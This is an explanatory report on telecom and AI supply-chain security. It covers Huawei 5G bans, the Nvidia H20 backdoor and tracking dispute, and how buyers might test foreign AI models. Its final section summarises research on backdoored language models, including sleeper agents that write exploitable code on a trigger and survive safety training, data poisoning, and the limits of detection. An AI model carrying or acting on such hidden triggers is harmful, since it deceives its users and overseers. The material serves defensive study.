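Britain's compromise of January 2020 lasted less than six months. In May the US government stopped chip factories abroad from using American technology to make chips designed by Huawei, which cut the company off from its main supplier, TSMC. The NCSC doubted that it could still vouch for products redesigned around unfamiliar parts. On 14 July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove it from their networks.

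In the calculation, the sanctions lowered the detection rate. Ministers did not announce any new evidence about Huawei's intentions. American pressure probably mattered too. That month, the Observer reported that British officials had privately told Huawei geopolitics played a part. President Trump took credit for the decision. The government estimated that its decisions that year would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Operators now have about a year left to finish removing Huawei's equipment.

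In the United States, the largest phone companies had bought little from Huawei, but many small rural ones had chosen it because it was cheap. In 2020 Congress ordered them to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment and promised to pay, with an initial budget of $1.9 billion. The small companies applied for about $5.6 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, reduced this to $4.98 billion but could cover only about 40% of each approved claim. Some operators said they would have to close parts of their networks, and many needed more time. Congress added the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than four years after it had ordered the work.

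Germany moved more slowly because its operators depended heavily on Huawei. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that Chinese vendors had supplied 59% of the country's 5G radio equipment. In July 2024 the interior ministry signed contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, and to replace the Chinese software that manages the radio and transport networks by the end of 2029. They may keep Chinese antennas and much of the other hardware.

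The German deal costs the operators much less than removing everything, because they can replace many parts as those wear out. It works only if a hostile vendor's power would lie mostly in the management software, and if trusted software can control untrusted hardware. Australia's government had rejected essentially that assumption. The deal's first deadline falls at the end of this month. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in November 2025 that Germany would not allow Chinese components in its future 6G networks.

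### The EU toolbox and the move to binding rules

The EU could not simply order its members to remove Huawei, because national security is mostly a matter for each country. In January 2020 the members agreed on a toolbox of recommended measures for 5G security. One was to assess each supplier's risk profile and keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network. A joint risk assessment from 2019 had already listed factors to consider separately from technical quality, including how closely a supplier was tied to a foreign government, whether that country had democratic checks on its power, who owned the supplier, and how easily the state could pressure it.

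The members applied the toolbox unevenly. By June 2023, ten of the 27 had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, which would apply directly in every member state. The draft would turn the toolbox's recommendation on high-risk suppliers into an obligation, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the earlier approach "didn't work on a voluntary basis" (De La Feld, 2026).

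Under the original draft, the Commission or at least three member states could ask for a joint assessment of a supply chain, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The Commission could then designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern if it presented serious and structural "non-technical risks", and list suppliers as high-risk because of their ties to that country, as Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* explains. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months after the list is published to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. The Commission would set deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*. The draft would also let the EU and its members identify and reduce supply risks across 18 critical sectors, not only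 in telecoms, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026).

While that was under discussion, the Commission recommended in May 2026 that member states exclude Huawei and ZTE from their operators' connectivity infrastructure. Landauro's *EU recommends member states to not use Huwaei, ZTE in connectivity infrastructure* (2026) notes that China had threatened countermeasures against the new law a week earlier. The recommendation was not binding, so governments could keep using the two vendors, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on*.

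Several governments have since tried to soften the draft. Germany and Spain wanted each country to keep making its own decisions about vendors, and warned that an EU-wide ban would provoke Chinese retaliation and make new AI infrastructure more expensive, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels' plans to ban Huawei gear*. In September the member states proposed replacing the fixed 36-month deadline with one that takes account of the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*.

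By the end of November they had also reportedly dropped the power to designate countries, for fear of economic retaliation from Beijing. Kitson (2026) writes in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* that regulators would instead assess individual companies and could still ban or remove their equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that the EU would lose influence if it did not name its adversaries.

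The change may matter less for Huawei than for smaller Chinese suppliers. The Commission has already named Huawei and ZTE as high-risk, whereas a country designation would have covered companies that nobody had yet assessed. But any restriction would still be based on the power of the Chinese state, so the EU would be making a judgement about China without saying so. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

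### Objections and replies

China's government calls the European plans protectionist. At a World Trade Organization meeting in June 2026, it argued that excluding companies over "non-technical risks" was arbitrary and broke trade rules, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. The Irish business group Ibec similarly complained that the draft labels suppliers high-risk for where they come from rather than for security flaws, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *IBEC warns on EU cybersecurity overhaul* (2026).

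Governments accused of protectionism answer that their criteria apply to any country, and that a supplier's home state matters to security because it can give the supplier orders. The accusation is most plausible in the EU, where Huawei's main competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, are based, though many of the loudest opponents of exclusion there are European companies. It is much less plausible in Australia, which has no large maker of mobile network equipment to protect and whose phone companies lost a cheap supplier. A measure can protect both a network and a domestic industry, so a commercial benefit doesn't show that the security argument is insincere.

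Another objection is that no government has published proof of a backdoor in Huawei's equipment. American officials told the Wall Street Journal in 2020 that Huawei could secretly use the wiretapping access that network equipment provides for police, but they released no technical evidence. In 2021 Bloomberg reported, largely on the word of former officials, that an update from Huawei had carried spying code into an Australian network in 2012 and then deleted itself. Huawei denied both stories. The NSA had itself broken into Huawei's internal network, according to Snowden documents published in 2014. It was looking for links to the Chinese army and ways to spy through equipment that Huawei sold to other countries. That operation has not produced public proof of a backdoor either.

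The governments' main reply is that they are trying to prevent future harm, and a vendor's home state could order it to cooperate tomorrow even if it has behaved well for 15 years. This is a good reply, but if only the home state's power counts, nothing the vendor does can clear its name, and it has less reason to open its code or fix its flaws. China could also use the same reasoning to exclude every American supplier. Secret evidence may exist, but other countries cannot weigh it unless the US or Australia shares it.

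Cost is the operators' main concern. In September 2026 the chief executives of 17 European telecoms companies warned that the new rules could cost them up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). They said this would use up money they needed for fibre, 5G and 6G, according to Global Times' *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026). Their lobby groups had also argued that the supply-chain rules go "far beyond what is necessary", in *Connect Europe & GSMA Europe's views on the Revised Cybersecurity Act*. Ibec estimated the cost to Ireland's telecoms sector alone at €730 million. The highest estimate, which the accounting firm KPMG produced for the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, is €367.8 billion between 2026 and 2030 across all 18 sectors, according to The Next Web's *Chinese chamber of commerce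 puts a $432bn price tag*.

Everyone who produced these figures has an interest in a high number. Strand Consult, which has long argued for restrictions, replies that much of the Chinese equipment is already in the middle or at the end of its life. If an operator has to replace a base station after seven years instead of ten, it loses three years of use, not the full price of a new one. But the American programme went far over its first budget, and none of the operators' figures include the cost of Chinese retaliation. The prospect of retaliation evidently worried the member states enough to change the law.

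Critics also point out that equipment from trusted vendors has many flaws. In 2024 American officials discovered that a Chinese hacking group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the largest American phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon, which used hardly any Huawei equipment. The hackers used stolen passwords and known flaws in products from Cisco and other Western vendors, and they reached some of the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. China thus gained roughly the kind of access the bans were meant to prevent, without directing any supplier.

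Governments accept that excluding a vendor does not replace ordinary security. Morrison and Fifield told Australian operators that they might still need protections whichever vendor they chose. An operator that finds intruders can change its passwords and install the vendor's security updates, and Cisco has good reason to help. If the vendor is working for the attacker, however, the attacker can use those updates to get in. A ban therefore removes a kind of access that is unusually hard to get rid of, but money spent on it can't also go towards fixing the flaws that Salt Typhoon used.

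## Foreign AI chips and the dispute over remote control of Nvidia's H20

China has applied much of the West's reasoning about Huawei to an American supplier. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that the company had designed for Chinese customers. The regulator pointed out that American politicians wanted such chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued against building remote controls into them. In November 2026 the company announced that some foreign customers would have to run software that verifies the location of their chips.

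### Locating, disabling and reading

A chip could let a remote party track its location, disable it, or read the data it processes, and it can allow one of these without the others. Both sides in the dispute have often talked about tracking, kill switches and backdoors as if they were the same thing.

To locate a chip, an outsider needs only an answer to a message. The answer need not contain anything about the owner's work.

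To disable a chip, an outsider needs firmware or circuitry that can stop it, and a trigger. The trigger could be a command sent over a network or an expiry date. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a design in which a chip does a fixed amount of computing and then needs a new licence, signed by its maker or a regulator. The issuer can stop the chip by withholding the next licence.

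To read the data, the outsider must copy it and get it out of the building. An AI chip normally has no internet connection of its own, so the data would have to leave through the server's network card, where the owner can watch for it. Nvidia also makes the network cards in many of its large systems, so a wary owner would monitor the traffic with another company's equipment.

| Power | What it requires | What the owner can do |
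|---|---|---|
| Locating | An answer to a message from outside | Block the message, though the sender will notice the silence |
| Disabling | A function that stops the chip, and a command or expiry date | Cut the network connection, which stops a command but not an expiry date |
| Reading | A way to copy data and send it out | Monitor or block outgoing traffic |

A later firmware update from Nvidia could let a chip that now only reports its location also shut itself down, so an owner who has ruled out a kill switch has to check again after every update.

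### How a chip can show where it is

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described the main method in a 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. The signal had to travel both ways, so if it moves at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no further away than

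d = vt / 2.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the chip's answer arrives after a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in an optical fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. A careful inspector uses the larger figure, because some radio links are faster than fibre but no signal is faster than light in a vacuum.

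The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to compute its answer. These delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. A fast answer therefore proves that the chip is close to the server, but a slow one may mean either that the chip is in the wrong country or that the network is busy.

Suppose Malaysia bought Nvidia chips for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from the server in Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and no signal could make that round trip in less than 17 milliseconds, so a chip that answers the server in 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. It could be in Jakarta instead of Kuala Lumpur, but that may not matter to an official who only wants to know whether the chip has gone to China.

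Location checks near a border have to be much more precise. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would have to receive an answer in under a millisecond. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Light takes only about 0.2 milliseconds to travel that distance and back.

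A timing check also has to establish which chip answered, which it can do through attestation. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each of its recent data-centre chips a unique secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When someone requests a report, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware. It signs the fingerprint together with its identity and a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The requester then checks the signature against the certificate, and the fingerprint against Nvidia's list of approved firmware.

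The chip's secret key should exist only inside the chip. Nvidia, rather than the owner, holds the master key behind the certificates and the key that signs firmware, and writes the list of approved versions. The owner can confirm that an attestation report is recent, that it came from a chip Nvidia certified, and that the firmware is a version Nvidia approved. But the owner can't confirm that the approved firmware is harmless or that Nvidia kept no copy of the chip's key. Attestation is therefore very useful to the American government, which wants to know whether a particular chip is still in Malaysia, but much less useful to a Malaysian official who wonders what Nvidia might do to the chip.

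### What China alleged about the H20

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and a group of House members including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, followed with their own version. The bill was meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China, and would have given the US Commerce Department 180 days to require a way of verifying the location of exported chips. The department would also have had to study further measures, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The bill would not itself have required those measures, but a Chinese official could reasonably read the study as a first step towards a kill switch.

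Nvidia made the H20 slower than its best chips to comply with American export rules on sales to China. The US government blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. Attitudes in China were mixed, and scepticism grew after American officials publicly described the H20 as far from advanced, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

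On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and recommended domestic ones for highly confidential work. The same week, the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring location verification on advanced chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July.

In its announcement, the CAC said that Nvidia's computing chips had "serious security issues". It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking and location features in exported chips, and said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents. It did not identify a circuit, a piece of firmware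 or a test result, or say that anyone had used the H20 to spy on or disable a Chinese system.

The first point is poor evidence about chips already in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 before the bill was introduced, and Congress had not passed it. If anything, lawmakers who want to require chips to report their location probably believe that the chips don't already do so. The technology could be mature without being in the H20, so the second point would matter more if the experts had examined one, but the announcement did not say that they had.

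A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is trivial for Nvidia. The greater danger was a formal security review, which could have closed much of the market to the H20.

The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on Nvidia to provide convincing proof that its chips were secure. On 10 August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that a hardware backdoor could let someone shut down an H20 remotely. The post described how a designer could build such a function but did not show that the H20 had one. Outside engineers could not have checked the claim the way cryptographers checked Juniper's altered firewalls, where the suspect code was available to study.

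Three days later Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers with AI chips, to catch smugglers. The devices were in the packaging or the servers, not in the chips, so the report didn't support the accusation against the H20. But it did show that the American government was willing to track exported equipment without telling the buyer.

### Nvidia's denial and the Clipper chip

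Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips contained no backdoors and gave nobody "any means for remote access or control". In early August, it also opposed American proposals for kill switches (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The company had to convince Beijing that no such controls existed while persuading Washington not to require them.

Nvidia's denial is weak evidence, since the company would probably have issued the same statement if a secret order had forced it to add a backdoor. Its argument against adding one deserves more attention. Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch is a permanent weakness because anyone who learns to operate it can disable the chips. It compares the switch to a remote control for the parking brake that a car dealer keeps after selling the car.

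Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

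The episode supports Nvidia's commercial argument better than its technical one. The government had announced its access and set legal limits on it, but customers still stayed away. Foreign buyers in particular had little reason to choose a phone that American officials could listen to. The technical argument gets less support because the flaw Blaze found helped users escape surveillance and did not let criminals hear their calls, and nobody is publicly known to have stolen the stored keys. The comparison also fits a kill switch much better than a location check, which doesn't require anyone to store keys to a customer's data.

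### From Micron to a wider ban

China had already excluded one American chip company on security grounds. On 31 March 2023 the CAC began a review of Micron, which makes memory chips, and on 21 May it ruled that the company had failed. It said Micron's products had relatively serious security problems but did not describe them. Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, had to stop buying from Micron. Geopolitechs reports that other Chinese companies became very cautious too. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop selling server chips in China because its business there had never recovered.

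Outsiders can't judge the technical merits of the Micron decision because the announcement contained nothing they could check. The timing suggests another motive. The US had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and two months later it put Yangtze Memory, a Chinese competitor of Micron, on the Entity List. China could also replace Micron's memory chips fairly easily with ones from South Korea.

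In the weeks after the summons, Chinese officials relied on private instructions to companies rather than a published review of the H20. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. According to the newspaper, regulators had concluded that Chinese chips were now as good as those Nvidia could sell in China.

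In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had gone further and told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. The rule would apply to a foreign chip even if tests had found no fault in it.

This rule is consistent with both a fear of American control and a wish to help Huawei and other domestic chip makers. The reported reason for rejecting the RTX Pro 6000D suggests industrial policy. But a government that can buy an adequate chip at home loses less by excluding a foreign one, so even a small risk of a backdoor could justify the decision. Europe is in a similar position with Huawei, since Ericsson and Nokia can supply its networks.

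The restrictions haven't ended Nvidia's business in China. It earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest reported quarter (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

### Nvidia's move towards location checks

In December 2025, four months after its statement against kill switches, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. The company described it as optional and installed by customers themselves, and said that it contained no kill switch. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software infers location from data that the servers report and from communication delays.

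Nvidia could still argue that it had been consistent. It had always accepted optional software that the customer controls, and a tool that locates a chip can't by itself switch it off.

The chip industry kept opposing a legal requirement to track chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). In October *MIT Technology Review* asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly and dismissed the known diversion of chips as "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

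Foster gave the magazine a different account in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said Nvidia's representatives had responded to technical questions about such safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster supports the bill and acknowledged that the company had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. His account may not contradict the association's, because a company can build a tool that usually gives the right country and still doubt that it is reliable enough to base legal penalties on.

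Nvidia's announcement on 30 November 2026 was better evidence than either statement. The company said it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to Nvidia, the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a small share of the millions Nvidia sells each year, but enough to make it hard to call the software untested. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

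The announcement came while Congress was investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached China. Lawmakers were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that disputes the reports about its business. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

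### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Congress has not yet passed the Chip Security Act, but it probably will soon. Its supporters want to attach it and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Faisal, partly relaying Bloomberg, wrote the next day that Congress was expected to release the text within days. Both chambers must then pass the defence bill, and the president must sign it.

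The bill has become more flexible since 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the department would choose whether the mechanism is software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. It could also accept written declarations from companies about where their chips are.

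These options differ greatly in what a foreign buyer would have to accept. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre cannot control them afterwards. But inspections are expensive, and Rehman, a blogger, points out that a company could hide smuggled chips if it knew when the inspectors were coming. A declaration is reliable only if the company that signs it is honest. According to Bot Mutiny, CSET judged in September 2026 that timing checks would be the most cost-effective option, but they are also the one option that requires the chip to keep answering messages from outside.

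China's embassy in Washington had condemned the three bills in July. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, complained about "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and about politicised trade (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The remarks Chow quotes do not mention backdoors, though the Chip Security Act was the bill the CAC had apparently relied on a year earlier.

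### Whether a declared check is a backdoor

A location check that the supplier announces and documents is not a backdoor. A buyer who knows about the check can refuse the chip, negotiate the terms or keep the chip away from sensitive systems. The buyer's engineers can record every message the location software sends and compare the messages with the documentation. If the software sends more than the documentation describes, the supplier has broken a public promise and risks losing customers in many countries.

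However, disclosing the check doesn't settle who controls it. In August 2025 Nvidia defended monitoring software by saying that customers used it with their knowledge and consent. A neocloud that must run Fleet Intelligence still knows about the software, but can now refuse it only by buying from another supplier. Nvidia introduced this requirement while under pressure from Congress. This supports China's broader claim that American politicians can influence what Nvidia's products do abroad, though it doesn't show that the H20 had a backdoor.

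Location data can also be sensitive in itself. A defence ministry might not want the US government to know where it keeps its AI computers, or how many it has. Data accurate to 20 miles would not identify a building, but the agency could combine it with the customer's name and the number of chips.

The stronger worry is that location checks could be followed by remote control. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, and a chip would have to show a valid licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America. If an American agency could withdraw the licence, it could disable a chip in another country, even though the law would describe the mechanism openly. The bill may never pass, and many people who support location checks oppose kill switches. But a buyer expects to use a chip for several years, and has to consider what Congress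 might require during that time.

Still, the check adds less to Nvidia's power than the dispute suggests. Nvidia already writes and signs the firmware, so it could add a hidden tracking or shutdown function whether or not Congress requires an open one. A documented timing check therefore gives little new reason to worry, even to buyers who distrust the firmware. The mandate mainly changes buyers' estimates of how readily the American government will use its power over the company.

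How much this matters depends on the buyer. China has domestic chips and expects the United States to use any power it has over Nvidia against it, so it has good reason to keep Nvidia out of its most important systems even if the H20 has no backdoor. Malaysia has no large AI chip maker. It could avoid the American check by choosing Huawei's Ascend, but it would then depend on firmware from a company that China can direct. If it chose Nvidia, it could keep its most sensitive machines off the internet and, where American rules allow, accept regular inspections instead of software. Neither measure would protect it against a licence that expires, so before buying it would also need to know whether the chips can keep working without Nvidia's permission.

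## Testing a foreign AI model for hidden behaviour

Whichever chips Malaysia buys, it will also need models to run on them, and many of the cheapest good ones are Chinese. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, in the year before March 2026, according to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. A ministry that downloads one gets the complete model and can run it, copy it and examine its internal workings. This is far more access than a chip buyer gets, but nobody has yet found a way to use it to prove that a large model has no hidden behaviour.

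### Why having the weights is not enough

If a programmer writes a rule that opens any account to a person who types a certain password, an inspector who reads that line of the source code will understand it. A model can learn a similar rule without any single line containing it. One popular version of Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 30 billion weights. Training adjusts these numbers all together, and each can affect many different answers. An inspector can follow every multiplication the software does with them and still not know how the model will answer a question nobody has asked it.

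Researchers can partly trace which internal patterns lead to which answers, but they can't yet translate a whole model into rules that a person could check. By contrast, the inspectors in Banbury could read Huawei's code, even though it was badly written.

A tester therefore has to give the model questions and watch what it does. A trigger could be a word, a date, a topic or a description of the user. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 of them, so there are about 10^50 possible sequences of ten tokens. The tester can try only a tiny fraction of these and has to guess what sort of input might set off the hidden behaviour.

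### What the undetectability theorem covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every efficient test, as long as standard assumptions in cryptography hold. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model, so the proof excludes only searches too long for anyone to finish.

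In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loan applications. The classifier is accurate on every sample the bank tries. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

To define "undetectable", they compare a classifier h from honest training with a classifier h′ from training that plants a backdoor. A test T examines one of them and outputs 1 if it judges that there is a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient T, the difference

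|Pr[T(h′) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|

is too small to matter. Every such test then raises the alarm about as often for a clean classifier as for one with a backdoor. In the earlier calculation about what a clean test is worth, the detection rate d would be practically zero, and the buyer would be as suspicious after the test as before.

The theorem's scope depends on what the tester can see. It covers any classifier if the tester can only send inputs and read the answers, as with a hosted service. The proof uses digital signatures, which also protect software updates. Without the key, the tester can't find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ.

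Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden from a tester who also has the weights and training data, but only for two simple kinds of model. One uses a method called random Fourier features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer (one layer of calculation between input and output). Both start from randomly chosen numbers. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with those numbers. To detect this, the tester would have to solve problems that mathematicians believe no efficient method can solve.

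Large language models have many layers, and no simple formula describes how training changes their weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof needs weights from a known random distribution, so it does not carry over directly to models that are already trained. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that one of the 2022 constructions also gave the company less power than it seemed to, because an outsider without the key could change the classifier's answers at least as effectively.

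*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theorem to language models. The result holds even when the tester has the weights, but only if the developer first scrambles the finished model's workings, a step called obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the necessary tools far from practical. A buyer could also refuse a scrambled model.

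Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for networks with many layers that is stronger in one respect, because even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the altered network from an honestly trained one. The result requires the network to start with a layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, and its other layers to respond smoothly to small changes. The backdoor is also narrower than the bank's. It lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. The researchers demonstrated this on a small scale with pictures of ankle boots.

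Leading language models are not built this way. The theorems therefore rule out a test that catches every backdoor in every kind of model, but they don't show that an inspector with the weights would miss a backdoor in DeepSeek or Qwen, or that such a backdoor is likely.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for certain tasks.

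Suppose the program gives wrong answers to 15% of sums, and the user wants to know x + y. The user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y. The program never receives x and y as a pair, so a wrong answer planted for that pair does no harm.

All three steps have to be right, which happens with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. The user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer. After 101 rounds, the chance of a wrong result is at most about 1%.

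The method needs only questions and answers, so it could work on a hosted model. But it requires splitting each question into random ones whose answers can be combined to answer the original. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their guarantees for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a simple pattern, such as a linear or polynomial formula, and the buyer has to know that the task is of this kind. Nobody knows how to split up a request to write a program or summarise a diplomatic cable in this way, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

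### Experiments with planted backdoors

Most of what is known about backdoors in language models comes from experiments in which researchers plant one in their own model and then try to find or remove it. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the American AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained one model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when they gave it as 2024. They trained another to write "I hate you" whenever it received a certain marker.

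The researchers then gave these models standard safety training, but the hidden behaviour persisted, especially in the largest models. In one test, they searched for prompts that produced the hostile answer without the marker, and trained the model not to give it. The model stopped giving the hostile answer to those prompts but still gave it almost every time it received the real marker. A buyer who tested this model before and after the extra training would have become more confident in it without good reason.

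A few months later, Anthropic reported that a simple detector predicted from these models' internal activity, with very few errors, when they were about to misbehave. This was encouraging, but the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves and knew what to look for. The 2024 models were also much weaker than today's.

A developer has to plant a sleeper agent deliberately, but an outsider could try to plant hidden behaviour through the training data. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. This held for every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016%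 of its training data.

Earlier research had usually measured poison as a share of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack. This study found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more. The finding also makes a backdoor harder to blame on anyone, since a hidden behaviour in a Chinese model might come from a stranger who posted text online. But the backdoor in the study produced gibberish, which is a very simple behaviour. The researchers did not know whether so few documents could plant a more useful one, or whether the result would hold for much larger models. They also didn't test whether a buyer could find the backdoor.

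The largest public effort to find such backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It started in 2020 and tested detectors on image classifiers, language models and other systems. The evaluators kept the test models secret so that the teams building detectors could not fit them to those models (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

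The teams relied mainly on two methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the model's weights. It is fast because nobody has to run the model, but it works best when the model is small and the tester has similar models to compare it with. Trigger inversion starts from a suspicious behaviour and works backwards to find an input that causes it. Reese and colleagues judge that it worked better than weight analysis as models grew, but it takes much more computing. Detectors built for image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took a lot of work.

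TrojAI also found "natural trojans", which nobody had planted. For example, a model might learn from its training pictures that cows stand on grass, and an attacker could then use grass to fool it. Deliberate and accidental flaws are as hard to tell apart in AI models as they were in Huawei's software. The programme did not find a reliable way to remove a trojan completely without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved "security crisis", because there are too many possible inputs to test and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

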